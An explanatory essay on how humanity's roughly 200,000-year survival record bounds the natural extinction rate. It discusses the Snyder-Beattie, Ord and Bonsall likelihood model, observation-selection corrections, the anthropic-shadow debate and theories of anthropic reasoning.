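# Bounding natural extinction risk from humanity's survival record

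## How 200,000 years of survival limits the extinction rate

Natural extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out from causes that do not depend on human activity, including asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, exploding stars, and natural hazards that nobody has noticed yet. Anthropogenic risk comes from human activity, such as nuclear war or engineered disease. Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival want to know how large the natural risk is, partly for its own sake and partly to compare it with anthropogenic risk.

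Nobody can measure the natural rate directly, because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) chose not to estimate it by adding up the chances that each known hazard would kill everybody, because those chances are very uncertain and any list omits undiscovered hazards, which could matter a good deal. Astronomers learned of gamma-ray bursts, intense beams of radiation from certain exploding or colliding stars, only because American satellites built to spot nuclear tests kept picking up flashes from other galaxies. Toby Ord said in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), that scientists found many of the known hazards within the last hundred years, and that he saw no particular sign that such discoveries were coming to an end.

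Toby Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall worked from how long humanity has already lasted. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were high, humanity would have been very unlikely to survive for 200,000 years, whatever the individual hazards were. Its survival therefore limits the combined risk from all natural hazards, including those nobody has identified. Ord is a philosopher who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall worked in mathematical ecology at the same university. Their paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in July 2019.

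The 2019 paper supplies the mathematics for an older idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued informally in a 2006 essay on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website that a species that has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years is unlikely to be wiped out by one in the next century. A Cambridge lecture by Ord (2015), *Will we cause our own extinction?*, is a closer forerunner. It used the fossil record to estimate that the total extinction risk from natural causes is less than 1% per century, and probably less than 0.1%.

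### The model and the calculation

Suppose that a thousand species each face a 10% risk of extinction every thousand years. On average, 900 of them remain after the first millennium, 810 after the second, about 349 after the tenth and about five after the fiftieth. The risk is constant in that it doesn't depend on a species' age, so each of the last five faces the same 10% risk in its next millennium as it did in its first.

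Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat humanity in the same way, with years in place of millennia. Write μ for the extinction rate, the chance of extinction per year, and T for the total time that humanity will turn out to last. The chance of lasting at least t years is then

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

where e is the constant 2.718… To survive t years, a species has to survive each of them in turn, so its chance is (1 − μ) multiplied by itself t times. For small rates that product is almost exactly e^(−μt).

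Used this way round, the formula starts from a known rate and yields a chance of survival. Humanity's situation is the reverse: the survival is known and the rate is not. So the authors use the same expression as a likelihood, which means how probable the observed evidence would be if a given rate were the true one:

L(μ) = e^(−μt)

If the natural extinction rate were one in a million per year, humanity would have had an 82% chance of surviving its first 200,000 years. That chance falls to 37% at a rate of 1 in 200,000 and to less than 2% at 1 in 50,000. This probability, called the likelihood of the rate, falls as the rate rises and is highest at a rate of zero. Humanity's survival, however long, therefore cannot be evidence against a near-zero natural risk, so the method gives only an upper bound.

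To turn the curve into a bound, somebody has to decide how improbable is too improbable. The authors' strict threshold is one in a million:

e^(−μ × 200,000) = 10^−6

μ × 200,000 = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8

μ ≈ 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10^−5

If the natural extinction rate were 1 in 14,500 a year, humanity would have had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" rounds this rate to 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.7% a century, and describes the true rate as almost guaranteed to be lower. The paper also calculates the rate μ at which the chance of surviving that long would have been one in ten. This is ln(10) / 200,000, or about 1.2 × 10^−5, which is 1 in 87,000 a year and a little over 0.1% a century. The paper describes the true rate as "likely" to be below that.

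Strictly speaking, the thresholds apply to the relative likelihood, which is the likelihood of a given extinction rate divided by the likelihood of a very low baseline rate, here 10^−8 per year. At the baseline rate, a species has a 99.8% chance of surviving 200,000 years, so dividing by its likelihood barely changes the result. The calculation also does not adjust for the observation selection effect that arises because only survivors can examine their own record.

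### Choosing a starting date

The bound is inversely proportional to the length of the track record, so the starting date is the one empirical input that matters. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried four starting dates.

| Starting point | Track record (years) | μ at relative likelihood 1 in 10 | μ at 1 in 100 | μ at 1 in a million | Strictest threshold as yearly odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomically modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10^−5 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 6.9 × 10^−5 | 1 in 14,500 |
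| Anatomically modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 7.3 × 10^−6 | 1.5 × 10^−5 | 4.4 × 10^−5 | 1 in 22,800 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 3.9 × 10^−6 | 7.8 × 10^−6 | 2.4 × 10^−5 | 1 in 42,600 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1.2 × 10^−6 | 2.3 × 10^−6 | 6.9 × 10^−6 | 1 in 145,000 |

The headline figure uses the shortest record, which rests on fossils from Omo Kibish in southern Ethiopia that earlier work had put at about 195,000 years old. Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022) revised that date in *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, using a thick bed of volcanic ash above the layer where the Omo I skeleton was found. The ash must be younger than the bones, but its grains are too fine to date directly. The team therefore matched its chemistry to deposits from an eruption of the Shala volcano, 350 km to the northeast, and dated crystals from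 the pumice there. The eruption happened 233,000 ± 22,000 years ago, so the skeleton is at least that old.

Putting 233,000 years into the formula gives an annual bound of 5.9 × 10^−5, or 1 in 16,900, at the one-in-a-million threshold, and 1 in 101,000 at the one-in-ten threshold. Even the low end of the range, 211,000 years, gives 1 in 15,300 at the one-in-a-million threshold. The redating tightens the bound by about a seventh and removes a possible objection that the 200,000-year figure was rounded up from the age of a 195,000-year-old fossil.

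The Moroccan fossils, from Jebel Irhoud, would tighten the bound more, but their status is less secure because the braincase may be more primitive than that of modern people. For older starting points, deciding who counts as humanity matters more than dating the fossils. Christian (2025), in *La nouvelle étude du crâne Yunxian 2 repousse les origines d'Homo sapiens*, reports on a study of a Chinese skull suggesting that the *sapiens* lineage may have begun to emerge more than a million years ago. A record of a million years would lower the strict bound to 1 in 72,000. But the start of a lineage is a branching point, like the split from the Neanderthals, and the creatures just after it were not yet anatomically modern. The two-million-year row counts the survival of a whole genus, which is easier than the survival of any one species in it. The choice to lead with 200,000 years looks right,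 since hardly anyone disputes that the people of that date were human, and every alternative makes the bound tighter.

### Likelihood, probability and priors

The strict bound uses a relative likelihood of one in a million. This means that if the rate were 1 in 14,000, a record this long would be about a million times less probable than under the baseline rate. It does not mean that there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the rate is above 1 in 14,000. That chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before considering the record, which statisticians call the prior. The updated probability of each rate, called the posterior, is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood.

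With some priors, the posterior probability that the extinction rate exceeds the strict bound equals the likelihood of surviving 200,000 years at that bound. With a uniform prior, which treats every yearly rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, both are one in a million. This result is more impressive than it may sound, because a uniform prior heavily favours high extinction rates. Before any evidence, it puts 99.99% of its weight on rates above 1 in 10,000 a year.

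A log-uniform prior is often more natural when even the order of magnitude of the rate is unknown. It gives equal weight to each factor of ten, so a rate between 10^−6 and 10^−5 is initially as likely as one between 10^−4 and 10^−3. A log-uniform prior from 10^−8 to 10^−2 gives about a 36% chance that the rate is above the strict bound. Updating on the survival record reduces this to roughly one in 10^8.

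A strong enough prior can also outweigh the evidence for the bound. Suppose someone thinks that only two rates are possible, the baseline of 10^−8 and the strict bound of 6.9 × 10^−5, and initially considers the higher one a million times more likely. After 200,000 years of survival, this person should consider the two equally probable. Such a prior is mathematically possible, but it would take extraordinary independent evidence of danger to justify it. A much weaker prior can outweigh the evidence for the softer bound of 1 in 87,000. Prior odds of ten to one in favour of that rate are enough to make it as probable as the baseline after the same period, and even the uniform prior leaves a 10% chance that the true rate is higher (the log-uniform one leaves about 0.6%). The strict bound therefore holds under almost any reasonable prior, while the softer one is closer to a sensible estimate.

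### The bound per century in *The Precipice*

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) presents the argument to general readers using risk per century. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, which is about 2 in a billion. Ord concludes with 99.9% confidence that the natural risk is below 0.34% per century, and gives a best guess of at most 0.05%.

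The 0.34% bound is lower than the paper's 0.7% because it uses a lower confidence level. Both come from the same evidence and the same formula, and a higher confidence level gives a higher, weaker bound. With 99.9% confidence the threshold is one in a thousand, whereas the paper's is one in a million. The logarithm of a thousand is 6.9, half the logarithm of a million (13.8), so the bound is half as high too.

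The best guess of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, corresponds to one extinction per 2,000 centuries. It is also the average of the posterior under a uniform prior. It is not an upper bound, though Ord's spoken versions blur this a little. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the track record implies a risk of "something less than one in 2000" per century, and in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode named after his book, he said the risk should be below about 1 in 1,000. A species with a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century has a 37% chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, so humanity's record would be unremarkable at that rate. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is still 14%, which would make the record only mildly lucky.

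Elsewhere in the conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord said that total natural risk cannot be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 per century. That may well be true, but showing it requires evidence beyond 2,000 centuries of survival, such as the frequency of mass extinctions. The chance of surviving that long is 82% at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per century and 98% at a rate ten times lower, so no one could tell the two rates apart from a single record of this length.

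### Is the rate constant?

All of these numbers assume that the extinction rate stayed constant. The authors justify this assumption with a pattern that the biologist Leigh Van Valen described in 1973 as the law of constant extinction. According to this law, a lineage's chance of dying out in the next interval does not depend on its age, within a given ecological setting. As *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains, Van Valen plotted the share of lineages still alive at each age on a logarithmic scale. The line on such a plot is straight if the risk is the same at every age, steepens if the risk rises with age, and flattens if it falls.

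Later work has found that extinction risk can rise, fall or stay constant with age, depending on the animals and the period. Two fossil studies estimated a parameter that equals 1 when age makes no difference and exceeds 1 when risk grows with age. For insects, *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found no age effect in the calm periods before and after the Permian crisis, but a parameter of about 9 during it, with a wide margin of error. For dinosaurs, *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reported a value close to 1 over the whole Late Cretaceous and about 1.5 during its final ten million years, when the group was in decline. Extinction risk seems to be roughly independent of age in ordinary times but not during crises.

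If humanity's natural extinction risk grew with the age of the species, the bound on today's rate would be looser. In models with this kind of age dependence, the current rate equals the average rate so far multiplied by the age parameter. The dinosaur figure of 1.5 would therefore loosen the strict bound from 1 in 14,500 to about 1 in 9,800, and the insect figure would loosen it to about 1 in 1,600. But those values describe lineages in a long decline or a mass extinction, and applying them to humanity would require a reason to think that natural conditions today resemble those at the end of the Permian.

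By contrast, young lineages of carnivores, planktonic foraminifera (single-celled sea creatures), and many marine animals died out more readily than old ones. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, cautions that it is unclear whether this is a general rule. If it holds for humans, the average past risk overstates the present risk, so the bound is conservative.

The marine pattern may arise without any lineage changing. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which every genus has a fixed resistance to extinction. Each extinction event removes the least resistant genera, with some luck involved. Fragile genera therefore tend to die out early, and the old ones that remain are mostly resistant. The model has one adjustable parameter, the amount of luck, and it accounted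 for 64% of the variation in survival across 84 extinction events. Letting resistance change with age barely improved the fit.

This result counts against Van Valen's law but is consistent with the human bound. Older genera in the model are safer on average because the fragile ones have already gone extinct. The likelihood calculation treats humanity in much the same way. We don't know whether our species is fragile or tough, but each further millennium of survival is more evidence that it is tough. However, the calculation assumes that risk is spread evenly through time, while the model's extinctions come in bursts.

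Bursts are no obstacle to the mathematics. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the rate may vary over time as μ(s), provided that one bounds its average,

Θ(t) = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ μ(s) ds

The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−Θ(t)t), the same formula with the average rate in place of the constant rate. All the figures in the table also hold for Θ.

The average risk over 200,000 years, however, can differ greatly from the risk in any particular part of that period. If natural risk had been zero until 10,000 years ago and 1 in 724 a year since then, the average over the whole period would exactly equal the strict bound, but the present rate would be twenty times higher. Applying the past average to the present century therefore requires assuming that natural hazards are no more dangerous to people now than they were to their ancestors. Ord and his co-authors think this holds for asteroids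 and volcanoes, and that people today are if anything harder to wipe out. They are less sure about natural disease, which modern travel can spread much further.

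## The observation-selection objection and the paper's four models

The calculation so far treats 200,000 years of survival as a result that could have come out differently. A critic can reply that anyone able to do the calculation was bound to find a record about that long. A species has to exist for some time before its members can date fossils and work out its age. If that takes 200,000 years, every species that examines its past will find that it has survived at least that long, however high the extinction rate.

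Suppose that human-like species arise on very many planets, and that each needs exactly 200,000 years to develop science. On half of the planets the extinction rate is 1 in a million per year, and 82% of species survive that long. On the other half the rate is 1 in 10,000 per year, and only about one species in 485 million does. Scientists on both kinds of planet find the same 200,000-year record. If they all apply the formula L(μ) = e^(−μt), they will all rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. Those on the dangerous planets will be wrong, and they can't discover this from the length of their record. The basic calculation ignores this observation selection effect.

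### What Earth's late formation rules out

An earlier version of the objection concerned planets. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argued that the survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years doesn't show that planet-destroying events are extremely rare, because observers always live on planets that have escaped them. Earth could have survived through extraordinary luck even if something sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years.

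They were writing about fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might cause a disaster. An official study had concluded that if such disasters were possible, natural cosmic-ray collisions would be far more likely than the collider to cause them. That is reassuring only if natural disasters of this kind are known to be rare. Astronomers can check this for most such disasters by looking elsewhere in space. For example, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years. The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or find traces of it elsewhere.

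Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using Earth's formation date. Suppose that sterilising events strike any given region of space at random, once every m years on average. A planet that formed t_p years after the Big Bang can have observers only if its region escaped such events until the planet formed, and then until observers evolved. The first requirement multiplies the planet's chance of having observers by e^(−t_p/m), so if m is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. The second multiplies every planet's chance by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the distribution of formation dates among planets with observers. The method therefore works without an estimate of how long observers take to evolve, the unknown that undermined the simpler argument.

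Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each stage of cosmic history, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that if sterilising events happened more often than once every 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth. They therefore put the rate at less than one event per billion years with 99.9% confidence, and less than one per 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence.

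The bound is tens of thousands of times lower than 1 in 14,000 a year, but it covers far fewer kinds of catastrophe. A catastrophe affects the formation dates that observers find only if it permanently removes a planet or the region where one would have formed. An asteroid that killed every human but left rats alive would leave Earth able to produce observers again later, so the argument puts no limit on how often such asteroids arrive. The bound also excludes disasters that become possible only with technology. Bounding the extinction rate of a single species requires a different correction.

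### Adding a wait for observerhood

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supply one by adding a second waiting time to their model. T is still the total time that the species lasts. S is the time it takes to reach what they call observerhood, the stage at which a species can study its own survival record, for example by dating fossils. They assume that S and T are independent, since asteroids and volcanoes take no notice of a species' intellectual progress. They then replace the basic likelihood with an adjusted one:

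L*(μ) = P(T > t | T > S, μ)

This is the share of species that last longer than t years, among those that reach observerhood, if the extinction rate is μ. If the share is close to 100% at every rate, a long record is no evidence about the rate. Thomas (2024) disputes taking observerhood for granted in this way, and argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that reaching it is itself evidence of a low rate.

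To calculate L*, write F_S(s) for the chance that a species which survives to year s has reached observerhood by then. Then

L*(μ) = ∫ₜ^∞ μe^(−μs) F_S(s) ds ÷ ∫₀^∞ μe^(−μs) F_S(s) ds

The lower integral counts every species that reaches observerhood, and the upper one counts only those that also last beyond t. The answer depends on the shape of F_S, which nobody knows, so the authors try four possible shapes.

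| Model | What it might represent | F_S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One chance step | A chance mutation that made hierarchical language possible | 1 − e^(−θt) |
| 2. One step at a rising rate (Weibull distribution) | Growing populations that speed up cultural change | 1 − e^(−(θt)^k), with k > 1 |
| 3. Several steps in sequence (Erlang distribution) | Gradual development of tools, culture and language | 1 − Σ e^(−θt)(θt)ⁿ/n!, summed from n = 0 to k − 1 |
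| 4. Fixed wait | Traits that accumulate on a set schedule | 0 before time τ, 1 after it |

The parameter θ sets the speed of the process. In Model 1, the expected wait is 1/θ years. In Model 2, k controls how steeply the rate rises, and in Model 3, k is the number of steps.

### One chance step

In Model 1, extinction and the step to observerhood are two random events, and the step comes first with probability θ/(θ + μ). Working out the integrals gives

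L*(μ) = e^(−μt) × [1 + μ(1 − e^(−θt))/θ]

The first factor is the original likelihood and the bracket is the correction. If observerhood usually comes quickly, θ is large, the bracket is close to 1 and the original bound stands. If observerhood is very slow, (1 − e^(−θt))/θ approaches t, which leaves

L*(μ) = (1 + μt)e^(−μt)

This is the most that a single chance step can do to the bound, even if the expected wait is billions of years.

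| Expected wait for observerhood | μ at relative likelihood 1 in 10 | μ at 1 in a million | Strict bound as yearly odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.2 × 10^−5 | 6.9 × 10^−5 | 1 in 14,500 |
| 20,000 years | 1.3 × 10^−5 | 7.4 × 10^−5 | 1 in 13,600 |
| 200,000 years | 1.7 × 10^−5 | 8.1 × 10^−5 | 1 in 12,300 |
| Slow limit | 1.9 × 10^−5 | 8.3 × 10^−5 | 1 in 12,000 |

(The paper prints values of θ for the two middle rows that are four times too high. Its bounds match the waits given here, apart from rounding.)

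The strict bound loosens by only a fifth, because 1 + μt grows linearly while e^(−μt) shrinks exponentially. At the original bound, the correction makes the survival record about 15 times more probable, but a slightly higher extinction rate cancels that increase. At the one-in-ten bound, e^(−μt) has decayed less, so the correction has a larger relative effect and loosens the bound by about two thirds.

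The correction is small because, under a high extinction rate, the few species that become observers tend to do so early. Suppose the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 per year and the step to becoming observers takes a million years on average. Only about one species in a thousand completes the step before dying out. Those that do take about 1,000 years on average, because species that need much longer almost always die out first. Their scientists therefore look back on a short past. A past of 200,000 years is evidence against such a rate, even though only surviving species can observe their past. The imaginary planets above were different because every species there needed exactly 200,000 years, so none could become observers early.

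### Several steps, or a rising rate

When observerhood is slow to arise, the chance of reaching it by time t grows in proportion to t^k in both Model 2 and Model 3. The physicist Brandon Carter used the same power law for the evolution of intelligent life, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) explains. In his model, life must get through n unlikely steps before its star burns out, and the more steps it needs, the closer to that deadline it is likely to finish. Extinction at a constant rate μ sets no such deadline, and the species that reach observerhood do so after about k/μ years. With two steps and an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, a typical observer would still find a past of only about 2,000 years.

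Putting t^k into the formula for L* gives

L*(μ) = e^(−μt) × [1 + μt + (μt)²/2! + … + (μt)^k/k!]

When k = 1, this is the slow limit of Model 1. It is also the chance that a disaster with yearly probability μ strikes at most k times in t years, so each extra step weakens the evidence as much as assuming the species could survive one more otherwise fatal disaster.

| k | Bound at relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Bound at 1 in a million |
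|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 3 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 9,400 |
| 14 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 4,900 |

The last row corresponds to the paper's example of what it would take for a 200,000-year record to be ordinary at the strict bound of 6.9 × 10^−5, or 1 in 14,500. In Model 2, it would take a k of about 14, with θ = 10^−7. Species that reached observerhood would then do so after 203,000 years on average, and humanity's record would be no evidence against a rate of 1 in 14,500. It would still be strong evidence against rates above 1 in 4,900.

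Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this version of the model as overconfident. Among species that reach observerhood, only about 3 in 10^14 would do so within their first 10,000 years, and about 1% within their first 100,000. The first figure is hard to defend for any process involving human culture. The second is easier to defend, since someone could reasonably think that small bands of ice-age foragers had about a 1% chance of learning to date fossils in half the time it actually took. But both figures exclude species that went extinct before reaching observerhood, so they make early success look more common than the model implies. Without extinction, a species in this example would typically need almost 10 million years to reach observerhood, so the model also makes humanity extremely early.

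### A fixed wait

Model 4 gives the objection everything it asks for. If observerhood always takes exactly τ years, then

L*(μ) = e^(−μ(t−τ))

and the first τ years of the record drop out. With a wait of 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 count, and the strict bound loosens from 1 in 14,500 to 1 in 724. With a wait of 200,000 years, L* equals 1 at every extinction rate and the record contains no information at all. Models 2 and 3 approach this case as k grows, provided that in Model 3 the steps also become shorter.

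The authors reply that biological and cultural change always involves some chance. At an annual extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who thinks humanity may have survived by luck on that scale should also allow that it could have developed science early by luck. The authors accept that language, writing and science were perhaps very unlikely to appear within 10,000 years of the first modern humans, but they think putting the odds below 1 in 200 million is far too confident.

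A small change to Model 4 shows how strong this reply is. Suppose that a species has a probability p of reaching observerhood after 10,000 years, and otherwise takes the full 200,000. If p is 1 in 1,000, the strict bound is 1 in 9,200. If p is one in a million, the bound is still 1 in 6,900, about twice the uncorrected rate. Under a high extinction rate, so few species last 200,000 years that even a handful of early developers would outnumber them, and most observers would again find that their species had a short history. The one-in-ten bound weakens more, from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 21,000 for the larger p and 1 in 12,000 for the smaller. Still, a critic who claims that the record is worthless has to put the chance of early observerhood at practically zero.

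### How early could observers have appeared?

The paper's only direct evidence on this is archaeological. Symbolic art, ornaments and finely shaped blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago. In parts of Africa they appear sporadically much earlier, and the authors cite artwork and advanced tools from 164,000 years ago. They argue that if some communities made the change more than 100,000 years before others, its timing was not fixed, and a much faster route to science "is not entirely out of the question."

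The two dates are weaker evidence than they appear. The earlier one comes from Pinnacle Point, on the coast of South Africa, where people gathered shellfish, made small stone blades and worked pigment. These activities only loosely count as "artwork". They were also not unique to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals gathered shellfish at Bajondillo Cave in Spain about 150,000 years ago, according to *Earliest Known Use of Marine Resources by Neanderthals*. *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea* dates possible pigments to at least 400,000 years ago in both Africa and Europe, and notes that researchers disagree about whether the earliest uses were symbolic.

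The later date has a different problem, because modern behaviour came late to Europe largely as a result of modern humans arriving late. *Neuroimaging supports the representational nature of the earliest human engravings* recounts that they settled the continent about 42,000 years ago and replaced the Neanderthals. The gap between the continents therefore does not show that two populations starting from the same point took very different times to reach the same stage.

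The African record by itself is better evidence. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed it region by region and found that innovations appeared at different times in different places and varied in how long they lasted. They attribute this to several interacting causes, with the size and connectedness of populations playing a key part, and see no sign of a simple change in the brain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues need this kind of contingency. But Scerri and Will also describe long periods of stasis, and say that it took many millennia to reach the critical mass at which culture began to build on itself. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* dates the start of cumulative change to about 100,000 years ago, a hundred millennia after the first anatomically modern humans. A slow, many-step process would be expected to produce a long delay like this.

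Beads also long predate fossil dating. In a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors complain that the paper defines an observer too loosely, and that people qualified to reason about this kind of bias have existed for only about 50 years. They are right that making ornaments is not enough to make someone an observer, and the paper's own stricter definition, which requires reliable data on the species' past, supports this. Their criticism weakens the argument itself less, because the argument requires only that observers could have appeared much earlier, whether or not any did.

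The African evidence makes it hard to believe that cumulative culture had to start when it did, but gives little reason to think that science could have arrived within 10,000 years. A more cautious assumption is that a species has a 1% chance of reaching observerhood after 100,000 years and otherwise takes 200,000 years. Under that assumption, the strict bound is about 1 in 5,400 a year and the one-in-ten bound is about 1 in 15,000 a year.

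## Whether the survival record needs correcting at all

The four models differ in how much they correct the survival record, but all are based on the assumption that it may need correcting. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) made the best-known case for that assumption in *Anthropic Shadow*. They argued that estimates of the frequency of deadly events based on Earth's past will be too low, because the worst events would have left nobody to make an estimate. They called the catastrophes that observers could never find in their own history the anthropic shadow.

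### The missing eruptions

Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose that such an eruption has a 0.5 chance of happening in any period of a million years, and that humanity survives each one with a chance of 0.1. Now picture 220 planets like Earth over one such period. On 110 of them nothing happens. The other 110 have an eruption, and people survive on 11. That leaves 121 inhabited planets, of which 11 had an eruption. The survivors therefore find eruptions in 1 period out of 11, although the true chance is 1 in 2. With P for the chance of an eruption and Q for the chance of surviving it, the frequency that survivors should expect is

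PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The true chance is 5.5 times higher, and the gap grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that if a type of disaster is sure to kill everyone, the historical record cannot give a trustworthy estimate of its probability. They used this conclusion to challenge the physicists Hut and Rees, who in 1983 had used natural cosmic-ray collisions to argue that particle colliders are safe.

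Human extinction has Q = 0 by definition, since no one survives it. If the conclusion is right, humanity's 200,000 years of survival put no limit on μ, the natural extinction rate.

### Survival is evidence too

Thomas replied in a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He accepts the arithmetic but denies that it gives a correction factor. Survivors who already know that the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 should expect to find a frequency of 1 in 11. Geologists instead know the frequency and want to infer the chance. To do that, they have to count their own survival as evidence along with the eruptions.

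Suppose the geological record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption. The true chance of an eruption per period might be 1/2, as in the example, or 1/11, which matches the record.

| | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Given survival, the record contains exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

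If survival is taken for granted, a single eruption favours the higher chance of eruption by about 4 to 1, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues described. But survival itself favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1, and the two together favour it by 72 to 1. Ignoring how deadly eruptions are and treating the record like 11 coin flips with one head gives exactly the same answer, because once the number of eruptions is known, the chance of surviving them all doesn't depend on how likely they were to happen. Thomas calls taking survival for granted a form of base-rate neglect, like reading a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

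The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* actually supports him. It gives humanity N occasions for disaster, each with a chance α of happening and, if it happens, a chance β of killing everyone. Apart from a constant, the probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is

α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

The part containing α is the ordinary formula for k heads in N flips, and it peaks at α = k/N, the observed frequency. The 5.5-fold gap disappears because the formula includes the observers' existence in the evidence. If k is zero, the record contains no information about how deadly the disasters are, as Ćirković and colleagues point out, but it is still evidence that they are rare.

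Survivorship bias is real in other settings. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians whether or not the diet helped. If the researcher had picked ten people on the diet at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be very good evidence. So it matters whether humanity's record is more like the first group or the second.

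### The Earthling and the Martian

To argue for the second, Thomas imagines an Earthling called Jack and a Martian called Jill. Eruptions threaten Earth, while Mars has no extinction risk. Jill studies Earth and learns everything Jack knows about its history. If a fatal eruption had happened on Earth, Jill could have discovered it, but Jack would never have existed.

Jill has watched a planet survive, and she can conclude that deadly eruptions are probably rare there without correcting for an anthropic shadow. Thomas argues that Jack should conclude the same, because their evidence differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Their shared knowledge is compatible with being either person, whatever the eruption rate is, so learning which one they are gives them no information about the rate. It doesn't matter that Jack couldn't have found different evidence. Burock (2025),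 in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, likewise argues that reasoning about selection has the same structure for observers as for anything else a process might select.

Fatal eruptions also affect how many people ever live, which creates a complication that Thomas expects to be controversial. Someone who knew only that they were a person, and then learned that they were Jack, would have some reason to favour a world with few people, because the chance of being Jack in particular is higher when there are fewer people to be. Thomas answers that in ordinary situations people should match their expectations to known chances, and not worry much about what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. Otherwise, even the odds they assign to a coin flip would depend on how the result affected the future population.

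The comparison also assumes that Jill was watching Earth from the start. If she had scanned millions of planets and reported only on one where somebody was still alive, she would be in the same position as the researcher with the centenarians. This assumption is the best one for a defender of the anthropic shadow to challenge.

### What the adjusted likelihood leaves out

Thomas makes the same criticism of the 2019 paper. The adjusted likelihood L* takes it as given that humanity reached observerhood, and asks what its age adds. But a species with a high extinction rate will probably die out before it reaches observerhood, so getting there is already evidence that μ is low. L* also omits something else that we know, which is that humanity reached observerhood before today. The full evidence is T ≥ t ≥ S: humanity has lasted at least t years, and became an observer at some point within them.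 Its likelihood is

P(T ≥ t ≥ S | μ) = F_S(t) × e^(−μt)

where F_S(t) is the chance of reaching observerhood by year t, given survival until then. This factor may be tiny, but it is equally tiny for every extinction rate, so it cancels when one rate is compared with another. What remains is e^(−μt), the likelihood before any correction, and the bound of 1 in 14,500 returns.

The difference is largest with a fixed wait of 200,000 years, where L* is the same for a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year as for 1 in a million. The full likelihood is e^(−20) for the first rate and e^(−0.2) for the second, which favours the lower rate by about 400 million to one. Thomas applies the same reasoning to Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation, and this raises the minimum average time between sterilising events from 2.5 billion to 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence.

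The cancellation depends on F_S being independent of μ, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also assumed. This might not hold if, for example, a harsh environment forced people to invent things sooner. But to offset odds of 400 million to one, the harsher world would have to make observerhood 400 million times more likely among the species that survived, and it is hard to think of a natural hazard that could do that.

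The 2019 paper's L* is useful even if Thomas is right, because it shows how much of the bound is left after granting the critic's main premise.

### Do theories of observers disagree?

Philosophers have two standard rules for reasoning from one's own existence. The self-sampling assumption tells people to reason as if they were drawn at random from all the observers in their universe, or from some narrower group called a reference class. The self-indication assumption adds that their existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. Both have awkward consequences, which Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) explain in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. The self-indication assumption leads people to favour heavily populated universes before they have looked at any of them, and conclusions under self-sampling can appear to depend on who belongs in the reference class.

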